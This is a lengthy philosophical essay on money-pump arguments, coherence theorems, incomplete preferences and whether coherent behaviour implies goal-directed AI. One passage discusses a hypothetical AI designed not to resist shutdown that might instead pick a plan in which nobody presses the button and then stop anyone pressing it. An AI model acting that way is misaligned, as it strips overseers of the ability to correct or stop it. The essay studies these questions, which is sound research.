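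Suppose she has a ticket with a two-in-three chance of winning the coin toss. She knows that if the ticket wins, a trader will offer to swap the toss for $1 million, and that she will accept. Her ticket therefore amounts to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which she likes less than the original gamble. If the trader offers to cancel the swap for a cent, she will pay, even though she could keep the original gamble for free by refusing the swap later. A resolute agent would refuse it, but she would then have to toss the coin when she would rather take the money.

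The philosopher Johanna Thoma objects that arguments like this one combine two standards of rationality. Backward induction makes sense if an agent should always pursue what it prefers at the moment of choice. A rule against plans that turn out worse than other available plans makes sense if the agent should do well by the preferences it had at the start. Thoma argues that neither standard supports both principles. Gustafsson replies that we can accept both standards, since they never conflict for an agent who maximizes expected utility, and that any conflict for an agent who violates independence is what the argument is meant to show. His reply works against someone who already accepts both standards, but someone who accepts only one can violate independence and still meet that standard.

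Transitivity requires more than the absence of cycles. Someone might prefer *A* to *B* and *B* to *C* but be indifferent between *A* and *C*. Gustafsson argues that a small payment should break the indifference, so that she prefers *C* to *A* minus a cent. If she still prefers *A* minus a cent to *B*, her preferences form a cycle, and the earlier pump applies. This argument for transitivity assumes that her preferences are complete.

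He finds no real money pump for continuity. The person who wouldn't accept any risk of death for an extra dollar would pay a cent to remove a one-in-ten risk of death, and would pay the same to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk. This may seem excessive, but it isn't a sure loss, because she gets a reduction in risk for her money.

A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Dutch books support similar arguments that an agent's degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability, but these arguments don't constrain its preferences.

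### Whether there are any coherence theorems

Writers on AI safety have often cited "coherence theorems" according to which an agent that can't be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that no such theorems exist. He compared what each cited result proves with what people cite it for.

The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey do not concern dominated strategies. People also cite Cox's theorem, but it concerns only degrees of belief. Wald's complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it takes the agent's utilities as given, so it already assumes that the agent's preferences over outcomes are complete and transitive. Thornley also examined a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro, which appears to be the original source of the claim. Omohundro tried to derive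 expected utility maximization from the absence of vulnerabilities, but he overlooked completeness.

Thornley is right about these theorems. One can still combine the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem with a separate money-pump argument for each axiom, as Gustafsson does for most of them. But the result would not be a theorem, because the money pumps depend on substantive premises about how agents choose. Thornley considers those premises especially doubtful in the case of completeness, which matters because Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms of expected utility theory also rely on completeness.

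### Indifference and preferential gaps

Completeness rules out preferential gaps. An agent has a preferential gap between *X* and *Y* if it lacks a preference between them and still lacks one when we slightly improve one of the options. Completeness may seem trivial because an agent facing *X* and *Y* has to do something, and if it sometimes takes one and sometimes the other, we could call it indifferent. But an indifferent agent would prefer the improved option.

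Thornley illustrates the difference between indifference and a preferential gap with money and keepsakes. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot we add a dollar to. Suppose she also has to choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. She might well still prefer neither after we add a dollar to the egg, in which case she has a preferential gap between the egg and the album.

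No single utility function can represent such preferences. Let *A+* be the egg with a dollar, *A* the egg alone and *B* the album. She prefers *A+* to *A*, so *A+* must have a higher utility. If we treat her lack of preference as indifference, *B* must have the same utility as both *A+* and *A*, which is impossible.

This pattern suggests a money pump, which Ruth Chang described in 1997. The agent starts with *A+*. Someone offers her *B* for it, and she may accept, since she doesn't prefer *A+* to *B*. Someone then offers her *A* for *B*, and again she may accept. If she accepts both offers, she has traded the egg and a dollar for the egg alone.

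Her preferences permit each of these trades but don't require either. Gustafsson agrees that this makes the scheme a poor one for the exploiter, who may end up merely exchanging an album for an egg and a dollar. In the cyclic pump, by contrast, the agent's preferences require the costly choice.

Thornley proposed that an agent should never take an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down, which removes even the chance of a loss. An agent that gives up *A+* for *B* will then refuse *A*. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it doesn't prefer *A* to *B*.

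Thornley showed that the rule never forces the agent to act against its preferences if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows the offers in advance and it uses backward induction. Suppose the agent has turned down *X* and must now choose between *Y* and *Z*. If *Y* is worse than *X*, the rule excludes *Y*. This would force the agent to act against its preferences only if *Z* were worse than *Y*. But then both would be worse than *X*, and the agent would have foreseen this and taken *X* at the start.

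### Petersen's results

Petersen (2023) developed this idea into a set of theorems in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences can never compel it to accept a sure loss, and opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences would permit it to. Opportunism is the stronger condition, and the only one of the two that Chang's pump threatens.

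Petersen's choice rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies to whole plans. The agent first finds the plans that are acceptable by its current preferences. It then rules out any of these that another of them strictly dominated at an earlier point, and may follow any plan that remains. The earlier comparison only breaks ties, so the agent never has to choose a plan it currently likes less than another.

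He does not assume that preferences are transitive. It is enough that they are strongly acyclic, meaning that there is no cycle in which the agent finds each option at least as good as the next and strictly prefers at least one. For such agents, Petersen proved results about different ways of planning:

- Agents that look ahead, choose the plan they like best and reconsider it at every step are opportunistic if they follow his rule. This holds when they know the outcomes of their choices. It also holds under uncertainty, as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.
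- Agents that use a form of backward induction are opportunistic if they follow his rule, even without that restriction on probabilities. A simpler rule that ignores earlier comparisons is not enough for them.
- Resolute agents avoid dominated plans by construction.

Petersen thus showed that an agent can have incomplete preferences and still never pursue a dominated strategy. This contradicts the claim that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. His theorems cover agents that understand the choices ahead of them, and he separately studied agents that discover options they hadn't considered. Such discoveries can restrict how an agent chooses between incomparable options, but he proved that some of those choices always remain open if preference and comparability are both transitive and chance plays no part.

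### Gustafsson's pump for completeness

Gustafsson replies to the objection that Chang's pump doesn't force anyone to do anything. He argues that a careful agent won't trade *A+* for *B*. If it made that trade and later took *A*, the first trade would have been the mistake, because that was when it gave up something better than what it ended up with. Whether the first trade was a mistake can't depend on what the agent does afterwards. So the agent should avoid a step that might lead to something worse than it could have now and can't lead to anything it prefers.

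This caution blocks Chang's pump but makes another one possible. Suppose the agent has the egg and there is a preferential gap between the egg and the album, which persists after price changes of a dollar or two. An exploiter makes up to four offers, and refusing all of them leaves the agent with the egg for free:

1. Pay $1 to keep the egg and receive no more offers.
2. Pay $2 to keep the egg and receive no more offers.
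3. Exchange the egg for the album.
4. Exchange the egg for the album and pay $1.

At the fourth offer, the agent might accept or refuse. Refusing the third offer could therefore lead it to pay $1 for an album it could have had for nothing, and couldn't lead to anything it prefers to the album. A cautious agent would accept the third offer. At the second offer, the agent is then choosing between the egg less $2 and the album, and might choose either. Refusing the first offer could therefore lead to the egg less $2, which is worse than the egg less $1, and couldn't lead to anything the agent prefers to the egg less $1. So the cautious agent accepts the first offer and pays $1 for an egg it already has.

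According to Gustafsson, an agent can have complete preferences without having already ranked every pair of options. It needs only a procedure for ranking any two options when it compares them. His analogy is a calculator, which uses a procedure to work out sums instead of storing the answers.

The pump depends on separability. An agent that follows Thornley's rule would not pay $1 for the album at the fourth offer, because it has just turned down a chance to get it for free, so it has no reason for caution at the third offer. Nor would it pay $2 at the second offer after refusing to pay $1 at the first. It can safely refuse the first offer and end up with the egg or the album without paying. Gustafsson would object that such an agent is influenced by options that no longer exist.

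Comparing past options to sunk costs is less persuasive here than in the cyclic case. People criticize attending to sunk costs because it leads someone to choose what they now consider worse. An agent with a preferential gap considers neither option worse, so it loses nothing by basing its choice on past options. The resolute coffee drinker, by contrast, has to refuse a cup that she prefers. There is no obvious reason why a competent agent would ignore the past, even if one thinks that a perfectly rational agent would.

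### Incomplete preferences as a committee

Wentworth made an early case for taking incomplete preferences seriously in his 2019 post *Why Subagents?*. He argued that a market of utility-maximizing traders need not have a utility function itself, even if nobody can exploit the market. In his example, an agent won't trade a mushroom pizza for an anchovy one, or an anchovy pizza for a mushroom one. These preferences don't make the agent exploitable, but no utility function over toppings represents them. He proposed thinking of any such system as a committee of utility maximizers that trades only if every member agrees.

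Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, later persuaded him that the committee would have a reason to change. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, presented the argument with two people who share a pizza and have these utilities:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes trades from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes trades from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. Before any offers arrive, they could sign a contract in which each gives up his veto.

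Suppose the pizza is equally likely to be mushroom or anchovy, and there will be one offer, equally likely to be anchovy or pepperoni. If David and John use their vetoes, they get mushroom 25 percent of the time, pepperoni 25 percent and anchovy 50 percent. If they sign the contract, the chance of anchovy stays at 50 percent, but pepperoni replaces mushroom and rises to 50 percent. Signing raises David's expected utility from 2.25 to 2.5 and John's from 1.75 to 2.

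The contract works less well if some offers are more common than others. If pepperoni offers are twice as likely as anchovy offers, David's expected utility is about 2.33 with or without the contract, so he has no reason to sign. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomizing the contract. If David gives up his veto with probability one half, the chance of anchovy again stays the same and both parties gain. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a contract like this is available whenever a system prefers one state to another and has no preference between either of them and some third state. If no three states fit this pattern, a utility function can represent the system's preferences. They conclude that systems with incomplete preferences have an incentive to complete them, and that avoiding dominated strategies implies utility maximization.

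Wentworth and Lorell present this as an intuitive argument that others should make rigorous, and they point out several gaps. David and John ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they sign the contract. This could be realistic if a designer or evolution sets the preferences beforehand. The argument also assumes that David and John agree about which offers are likely. If they disagree, there may be no contract they both want, although they might still reach a deal by betting with each other.

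### Whether the committee has to become one agent

In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replied that the argument covers only one rule for choosing with incomplete preferences. Under this rule, the committee turns down any trade that would immediately make a member worse off, regardless of what may follow. He agreed that agents with this veto rule can pursue dominated strategies, but other rules are available.

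The pizza example shows what difference another rule would make. Take the version with equally likely offers and compare the four policies that David and John could adopt for the two disputed trades:

| Policy | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Veto both trades | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Allow both trades | 2.5 | 2 |
| Allow only mushroom to anchovy | 2.75 | 1.5 |
| Allow only anchovy to pepperoni | 2 | 2.25 |

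Allowing both trades is better for both members than vetoing both, so a committee that compares whole plans, as Petersen's rule requires, would never veto both. It could adopt any of the other three plans, since none of them is better for both members than another. It avoids the dominated plan without deciding whose preferences matter more.

Yet each of these three policies fits a complete ranking of the toppings. Allowing both trades fits a ranking of pepperoni over anchovy over mushroom. Allowing only the trade from mushroom to anchovy fits David's ranking, and allowing only the trade from anchovy to pepperoni fits John's. Anyone who watched the committee carry out its plan could therefore describe the committee as having complete preferences.

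Wentworth raised this objection in a comment on Petersen's article. As he understood the rule, the agent picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves as though its preferences were complete. Petersen had anticipated a similar objection, and distinguished what an agent's preferences permit from what it does. He imagined a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show that it preferred hay.

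Petersen and Wentworth disagree partly because they are asking different questions. Petersen is describing the agent's preferences, and he is right about them, because the mule could have gone to the water and might do so next time. Wentworth is interested in what the agent will do after it has chosen, because Thornley had proposed using preferential gaps to design an AI system that doesn't resist being shut down. Wentworth worried that such a system might choose a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button, and then prevent anyone from pressing it. Petersen's theorems rule out dominated plans, but they don't determine which of the undominated plans the system would follow.

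### Whether advanced AI would avoid exploitation

Even a perfect set of money pumps would show that competent agents satisfy the axioms only if competent agents avoid being pumped. The philosopher Adam Bales examined this assumption in 2023 for artificial general intelligence, by which he meant AI systems roughly as capable as humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The usual argument for the assumption is that developers and competition will make such systems more capable, and that being exploitable makes a system less capable.

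Bales doubted that being unexploitable has large benefits. Exploitable preferences do harm only if somebody knows about them, wants to exploit them and can. Even a system with perfectly consistent preferences can lose money in other ways, for example to a fraudster or to an investor who understands the stock market better.

He also argued that consistency has drawbacks. Developers could instead spend the effort making the system better at something else, such as financial reasoning. Exactly maximizing expected utility is computationally intractable if the system distinguishes finely enough between possible states of the world. And if an AI system with cyclic preferences builds a successor without the cycle, the successor will sometimes pay for things that the original considers worse.

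Companies provide some evidence for his view. Many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. If Alice ranks three proposals *Z*, *X*, *Y*, Bob ranks them *X*, *Y*, *Z*, and Carol ranks them *Y*, *Z*, *X*, then majorities prefer *X* to *Y*, *Y* to *Z*, and *Z* to *X*. Intense competition between companies hasn't eliminated majority voting, so either such cycles rarely do much harm or voting has benefits that outweigh the harm.

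The evidence is indirect, since boards vote on few proposals and control who can make them. A system that accepts thousands of offers a day from strangers would have more to lose. Bales's conclusion allows for this, since he expected the pressure for competence to push AI systems toward approximately maximizing expected utility, especially in situations they are likely to meet and where exploitation is a serious risk.

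### What avoiding exploitation requires

How consistent an agent must be to avoid a money pump depends on which of the argument's premises are true of it. If nobody makes it the relevant offers, it needs no consistency. A rock, for example, cannot be pumped because it never trades. In practice, an agent that does trade is under pressure to be consistent only about the options in cycles of trades it is likely to be offered, not about all possible lotteries.

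An agent that doesn't know what offers are coming may lose money whatever its preferences are, so the loss is no evidence against them. If the agent knows the offers but chooses without looking ahead, even the simple pump works when its preferences are cyclic. An agent with cyclic preferences can avoid that pump by using backward induction, but not the pump in which the trader asks for payment first.

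Separability makes the greatest difference to whether an agent is vulnerable to money pumps. An agent with separable preferences considers only its remaining options. It is vulnerable if its preferences are cyclic or violate independence, and, if it is also cautious in Gustafsson's sense, if they are incomplete. An agent that remembers what it has turned down can keep incomplete preferences without being vulnerable. It can also avoid loss with cyclic preferences or preferences that violate independence, but only by sometimes acting against them. Neither agent needs to satisfy continuity, since no known money pump guarantees a loss to an agent that violates it.

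An agent that knows its options, plans ahead and never acts against its current preferences therefore still has good reason to avoid cycles, including those with some indifference. Gustafsson's arguments against those cycles, unlike his argument for transitivity, don't assume completeness. As Petersen notes, preferences without such cycles can always be extended to a complete and transitive ranking. There may be many such rankings, though, and the agent doesn't need to have settled on one to avoid exploitation.

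## Whether coherent behaviour is goal-directed behaviour

If an agent satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, some utility function represents its preferences, but is the agent goal-directed? We usually call something goal-directed if it acts to bring about certain outcomes across varied circumstances. For example, someone who wants to get to work takes the bus when the car won't start, and walks when the buses aren't running. The axioms require an agent's preferences to be consistent with one another, but they don't limit what the preferences are about.

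### The argument from competence to goals

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* and earlier writings that violations of coherence are costly. Strong enough optimization should therefore remove any violation that people could predict in advance. Many readers took this as an argument that advanced AI systems will pursue goals. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, reconstructs that argument roughly as follows:

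1. Whatever an agent cares about, it does best to assign consistent values to those things and maximize expected value. Otherwise it will, in some situations, do worse by its own standards.
2. Advanced AI systems will tend to avoid choices that are worse by their own standards, because their developers, competition and their own efforts will have improved how they choose.
3. So advanced AI systems will roughly maximize expected utility.
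4. To maximize expected utility is to pursue whatever has high utility, which is much the same as being goal-directed.

If we add that very capable systems with goals unlike ours are dangerous, this becomes an argument about the risks of AI.

Money-pump arguments concern the first two premises, not the fourth, which may depend on an ambiguity in the term "utility function". In step 3, a utility function can be any assignment of numbers that fits the system's choices, but in step 4 it has to describe something the system is trying to achieve.

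### Shah's objection

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that coherence doesn't imply goal-directedness, because any behaviour at all maximizes some utility function. Take any policy, meaning a rule that selects an action *a* after each possible history *h*, and define

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy selects *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise.

A system that follows the policy scores 1 at every step, which is the highest possible score, and any departure loses a point.

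For example, imagine a robot whose motors run on a random number generator. It twitches left, left, right, left, right. Suppose a utility function awards one point for each step that matches this sequence. The robot scores 5, and any other sequence of five twitches scores at most 4, so the robot's random twitching has maximized this utility function.

The construction needs a small fix if the system can end its own run. Suppose a policy switches the robot off at the third of ten steps. Following the policy earns 3 points, but the robot could earn up to 9 by disobeying at the third step and obeying from then on. A commenter who had used a similar construction in a paper pointed this out and suggested awarding no points once the robot has disobeyed, so that disobeying at the third step earns only 2.

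The axioms about lotteries don't exclude this function. As Shah noted, if an observer sees only which history a system brings about, with no chance involved, the axioms require little more than transitive preferences over histories. Ranking the actual history above all others meets that requirement.

Shah's other examples include an agent that always takes whichever option has the label "A". Neither it nor the twitching robot seems to have goals, and it isn't clear what exploiting either of them would mean. Restricting the argument to intelligent systems would not exclude every such case, because a system might predict the world very accurately, and know how to change it, without using that knowledge to select its actions. Shah agreed that nobody would build such a system, but that is a fact about the people who build AI systems, and no coherence theorem implies it.

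The objection also applies to the common argument that maximizing even a slightly wrong utility function would be catastrophic. Suppose a utility function gives each history a 1 or a 0, and wrongly gives a 1 to a history in which somebody needlessly stubs a toe. Maximizing it could lead to a stubbed toe. The argument is more plausible for utility functions that get some broad human concern slightly wrong, but those functions already describe goals.

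Shah thought that people were likely to build AI systems that have goals, but he concluded that anyone who predicts this needs a premise besides coherence. He argued that all behaviour maximizes some utility function but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximizing a utility function doesn't make behaviour goal-directed. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* describes this reasoning as technically sound but argues that Shah missed an important connection between coherence and goals.

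### The rock and the thermostat

A preference for sitting still trivially fits the rock's behaviour. At least two kinds of utility function fit the thermostat's. One assigns a point whenever the thermostat turns the heater on below the set temperature or off above it. Another assigns more points the closer the room is to the set temperature.

The two functions give the thermostat different scores if someone replaces the heater with an air conditioner. When the room gets cold, the thermostat turns the air conditioner on, which makes the room colder. The thermostat still scores as high as possible on the first function, but as low as possible on the second. A person who wanted a warm room would notice the problem and switch the air conditioner off.

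The temperature function describes a goal, but the thermostat serves it only while the equipment works as usual. Shah's construction always yields a function like the first one, which scores the system's actions rather than their effects. The system has the same "goal" in every circumstance only because that goal is to do whatever the system would do anyway.

Shah considered whether we could find out what a system really prefers by asking which of two histories it would choose if it had plenty of time to think, but objected that we could ask the same question about a rock. Someone who answers that a rock can't choose would need a definition of choosing that includes AI systems and excludes rocks and thermostats.

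### What counts as an outcome

Whether coherence rules out any behaviour depends on what we count as an outcome. Suppose a system starts in a central room *C* and can go left to room *A* or right to room *B*, both of which lead back to *C*. The system goes left first and then alternates forever.

If the outcomes are whole histories, alternating between left and right can be the only optimal behaviour. We could award a point for going left first and a point for every later turn that differs from the one before. Only the alternating system earns every available point.

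Now suppose instead that rewards depend only on which room the system is in, and that each step multiplies the value of later rewards by a discount factor *γ* between 0 and 1. Let *r* be the reward for being in a room. The best total reward obtainable from *C*, written *V*(*C*), then satisfies

*V*(*C*) = *r*(*C*) + *γ* max[*r*(*A*), *r*(*B*)] + *γ*²*V*(*C*).

The last term is the same whichever way the system turns, since both rooms lead back to *C*. If *r*(*A*) is greater than *r*(*B*), the system should always go left, and if it is smaller, always right. If the two are equal, every pattern of turns is optimal. Alternating is therefore never the only optimal behaviour. With *γ* = 0.9, a reward of 1 in *A* and no reward elsewhere, always going left has a value of about 4.74, while alternating, starting with left, has a value of about 2.62.

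Richard Ngo (2019) discusses a similar case in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*. A traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are world-states (snapshots of the world at a moment), the traveller has spent $150 to get back to the same outcome. If they are world-trajectories (everything that happens from beginning to end), the traveller may simply like round trips. Yudkowsky used a journey like this as an example of incoherence, so he evidently did not have trajectories in mind. But no coherence theorem requires a utility function to be about states.

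Requiring goals to be about states of the world would also exclude some ordinary goals. Ngo imagines an author who wants at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years. The state of the world at any one time might not show whether she succeeded, because the records of earlier readers may be lost or false. Shah gave the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song, and who wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that he had played the rest. Many people also care about keeping promises, which depends on what they said in the past.

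Even restricting preferences to states rules out little behaviour if the states are detailed enough. The traveller returns to San Francisco older and with new memories, so the final state is not strictly the same as the initial one. Similarly, if we treat the alternating system's state "in *A*, having last visited *B*" as different from "in *A*, having last visited *A*", we can reward only the former and its counterpart, "in *B*, having last visited *A*", and alternating becomes optimal. Ngo concludes that observed behaviour counts as incoherent only if we classify outcomes by the features that people consider important. He recommends using the openly subjective notion of goal-directedness, rather than formal coherence, to predict real behaviour. In a later note he said he had lost confidence in his two definitions but stood by the broad argument.

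Philosophers had met the same problem when discussing people. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome described a man, Maurice, who prefers a trip to Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. He prefers staying at home to Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks staying at home when he could have gone to the mountains would be cowardly. His preferences appear to form a cycle. The cycle disappears if staying at home after turning down the mountains counts as a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome.

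Maurice's reason is a good one. But as with the Allais choices, redescribing the outcomes weakens the axioms, and if we may always redescribe them, transitivity rules out no pattern of choices. Broome therefore proposed that we treat outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice might be such a difference, but a slight change in the rustling of leaves would not be.

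On Broome's account, the axioms have content because we add a judgement about what it is rational to care about. This works reasonably well for Maurice, because we can discuss his reasons with him, but it is much harder to apply to a bacterium. Anyone who wanted to use the theorems to explain what agents are would also need an account of reasons.

A commenter on the debate instead proposes replacing the judgement with a fact about how systems come to exist. Two histories would count as the same outcome if no optimization process in our world distinguishes them. Most rustling leaves presumably make no difference to natural selection, so an *E. coli* cell that wasted energy responding to them would count as incoherent. This is a promising way to study evolved or trained systems. But to use it, we first have to identify the optimization processes and what they select for, which is close to our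 original question about goals.

### What the theorems add once outcomes are fixed

In an exchange with Shah under *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Wentworth objected to the claim that one can describe all behaviour as utility maximization. He considered it misleading because it is true only under a trivial notion of outcomes. On his view, a coherence theorem starts from an account of resources and outcomes and derives a utility function from it. If the account is sensible, many systems will fail the theorem's conditions.

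Suppose a bacterium feeds at two patches of sugar. The last unit of energy it spends at the first patch yields three units of sugar, and the last unit it spends at the second yields five. Moving a unit of energy from the first patch to the second would gain two units of sugar for the same energy. If the outcome is the amount of sugar, the cell's behaviour is not optimal under any utility function that increases with sugar. A biologist could measure whether a real cell behaves this way. Wentworth thought we would learn something from such a prediction even if it turned out to be false.

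*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* makes a similar point with a policy that moves between states until it reaches a final one, where only final states have value. Suppose final states *P* and *Q* are both reachable from two starting points, and the policy goes to *P* from one and *Q* from the other. The first choice is optimal only if *P* is worth at least as much as *Q*, and the second only if *Q* is worth at least as much as *P*, so the policy is optimal only if they are equally valuable. If a chain of such constraints connects all the final states, the policy is optimal only for a utility function that values them all equally.

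To apply this test, we need to know what the policy would do from several starting points, since a single run shows only one final state. We also have to decide beforehand that only final states matter. If the route also matters, a policy could reach different final states from different starting points and still be consistent.

Shah agreed with most of this. He wrote that the theorems do constrain a system's behaviour if we know which resources are scarce and that the system has no preferences about how it uses them. He had been arguing against a more abstract claim, that we can infer goals from intelligence alone. Wentworth accepted the distinction, though he thought that many readers of Shah's argument now underestimated how often the theorems are useful. Each is right about a different use of the theorems. A biologist can use a coherence theorem to find out whether a cell gathers sugar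 efficiently, but must already have a reason to treat sugar as the outcome, because the theorem doesn't provide one.

### Coherence as a pressure toward goals

Grace accepts that coherence is logically consistent with any behaviour but doesn't think this settles what we should expect, because coherence can make some kinds of behaviour more likely without ruling out the others. She also argues that a system isn't coherent just because an observer can invent a utility function that fits its behaviour. The behaviour has to be consistent with the preferences and beliefs the system actually has.

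Her example is an assistant program that buys a gym membership for its user:

1. It agrees to a basic membership for $5 a week.
2. It upgrades to a $7 membership, which adds morning classes.
3. It accepts a discount of $1 a week for using the gym only in the evenings.

The user now pays $6 a week for a membership without usable morning classes, which is no better than the original $5 one. An observer could say that the program likes this exact sequence of purchases. But if its preferences are really about gym access and money, and it weighs them inconsistently from one comparison to the next, then it has wasted a dollar a week by its own standards. In that case it has a reason to change its preferences, and so do its developers if they can alter it.

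A system's internal preferences can affect its future behaviour even when its present behaviour gives no sign of them. Grace compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will let the other decide. Both cars are stationary, but we would expect the second couple to settle their disagreement eventually and drive off.

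Grace conjectures that coherence usually makes a system more goal-directed. Suppose a creature is indifferent to buying red balls at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls. If it becomes more consistent, it will probably settle on a price of about twelve, and is unlikely to develop a strong preference for one particular sequence of purchases. It will waste fewer balls and so pursue much the same things more effectively. A company wastes effort in a similar way when it keeps changing chief executives and each has different priorities.

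This is plausible for creatures that want balls or money, but less clear for those whose preferences are about their own conduct. A person who keeps most promises but breaks a few for no good reason could become more coherent by keeping all of them. That would make her more reliable, but not more inclined to steer the world toward particular outcomes. So the effect of becoming more coherent depends on what the preferences were about before the change.

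AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary written primarily by Grace, lists conditions for pressure towards coherence to change a system without outside help. The system has to be able to detect its inconsistency and alter its own preferences. The likely losses have to be large enough to be worth preventing, and the prospect of loss has to motivate the system to become coherent. It might instead conclude that losing money is good, since every exchange that led to the loss was good. The pressure may often be too weak to matter, and Grace notes that people still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution.

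In the comments under Grace's post, Shah replied that her argument already assumes a system that cares about something. Grace then distinguished systems with weak goals, where outcomes sometimes influence decisions, from systems with strong goals, which pursue outcomes consistently and effectively. On her account, coherence helps turn weak goals into strong ones. Shah agreed that this argument makes sense but didn't know how strong the effect is. He had been questioning the earlier step, from being intelligent to having even weak goals, and Grace hadn't meant to defend that step with coherence. Neither the rock nor the robot driven by random numbers has preferences of the relevant kind, so neither is under any internal pressure to change.

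Ngo objected instead that nobody had explained what it means for a real system to maximize expected utility, if it means more than that some function fits the system's behaviour. In a note to the post, Grace suggests that a preference is perhaps whatever tends to favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, but Ngo pointed out that this too defines preference in terms of behaviour. He compared utility with the "health points" of characters in computer games. Theorems about health points might be correct, and health is real, but the theorems wouldn't explain what makes a person healthy.

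Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, replied that a theory of health points would be a great advance if it helped doctors decide whom to treat first, even if it didn't fully explain injury. Ngo agreed about deciding whom to treat, but wouldn't want anyone to design an artificial liver by maximizing its health points. Ngo's analogy fits the as-if reading of the theorems, in which a utility function can predict a system's choices without explaining how its concepts, instincts and desires produce them.

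### Why a system would care about outcomes

Yudkowsky returned to the dispute in a 2026 comment under Shah's post, arguing that the objection had missed how the argument works in practice. If a training process grades an AI system on later results, it will give low grades to strategies that trade in circles and end up with less, so training will remove a strong preference for circular trades. He argued that the same holds for evolution, and that this is why animals mostly behave as if they rank what they want.

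Another commenter replied that this argument has two parts. The first is that outcomes are what matter to the system, and the second is that a highly competent system that cares about outcomes will pursue them consistently. Coherence theorems bear on the second part. Yudkowsky's point about training is a reasonable argument for the first, but it is a claim about how developers train AI systems and what that training produces.

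The same commenter imagined a class of teenagers running a pretend stock market who don't care about ending the lesson with a lot of pretend money and enjoy making the prices briefly show rude or silly numbers. Anyone who did want the money could easily profit from them, yet the teenagers aren't failing at anything they are trying to do. A third participant objected that such traders would soon run out of money, leaving the market to those who trade consistently. That is true if running out of money prevents someone from trading, in which case the rules of the market favour people who care about money, or at least act as if they do.

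Some participants wanted to count the claim about training as a "coherence argument", which would let them say that coherence arguments do imply goals. This disagreement is mainly about a label, because under either definition the premise that a system cares about outcomes needs evidence about how the system came to be. If developers grade an AI system on the results of long tasks, that is some evidence for the premise, though the system might instead learn rules of conduct that produced good results only in training.

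### Requiring a simple utility function

One could also keep the idea that agents maximize utility but restrict which utility functions count. Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the mathematics of AI alignment, agreed with Shah that expected utility maximization is an empty condition without further constraints. But Kosoy thought the right response was to look for better assumptions, because goal-directed systems are important enough to need a theory.

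A natural constraint is to require that the utility function be simple. Shah's construction copies a system's whole policy into the utility function, so the function is as complicated as the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Shah expected that a system with an explicitly represented utility function would usually be goal-directed, because such a function has to be fairly simple.

One can turn this into a score. Let *K* be the length of the shortest description of something, in bits. For each candidate utility function *U*, find the simplest policy that does at least as well on *U* as the system does, and subtract *K*(*U*) from the complexity of that policy. The system's score is the largest such difference:

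score(*π*) = max over *U* of [*K*(simplest policy at least as good as *π* on *U*) − *K*(*U*)]

A high score means that a short description of a goal accounts for behaviour that no short policy could match. The robot that twitches left or right at random a thousand times scores about zero, because describing its twitches takes about a thousand bits, and so does describing the utility function that rewards exactly those twitches. A utility function that is indifferent between everything is very short, but a policy of doing nothing does equally well on it, so it gives no positive score either. The rock, the thermostat and the agent that always picks "A" all have very short policies, so they also score close to zero.

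A chess program should score higher, because the rules of chess are short and playing well is hard. However, a very short program could play perfect chess by searching every possible continuation, although it would never finish in practice. In general, the policy "do whatever maximizes *U*" is hardly longer than *U* itself, so no system can score much above zero if *K* ignores running time. The measure must therefore count only policies that run fast enough to be usable. If the rules of chess take 10,000 bits and no fast policy of less than a million bits plays as well as the program, the program scores at least 990,000.

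This excludes Shah's examples without needing a list of permitted outcomes. But the score depends on the language we write the descriptions in and on how much running time we allow. The thermostat also scores almost nothing for keeping a room warm. Carnap would have allowed that departure from ordinary usage if the new concept led to useful laws.

### Agents and devices

Another approach compares the explanation in terms of goals with an explanation that doesn't mention them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished the physical stance, in which we explain a system by its mechanism, from the intentional stance, in which we explain it by its beliefs and goals. People find the physical stance more useful for planets and the intentional stance more useful for animals. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this into a calculation. They describe a device directly by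 a mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent by the function it optimizes. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a system is an agent, given its behaviour *b*:

P(agent | *b*) = P(*b* | agent)P(agent) / [P(*b* | agent)P(agent) + P(*b* | device)P(device)]

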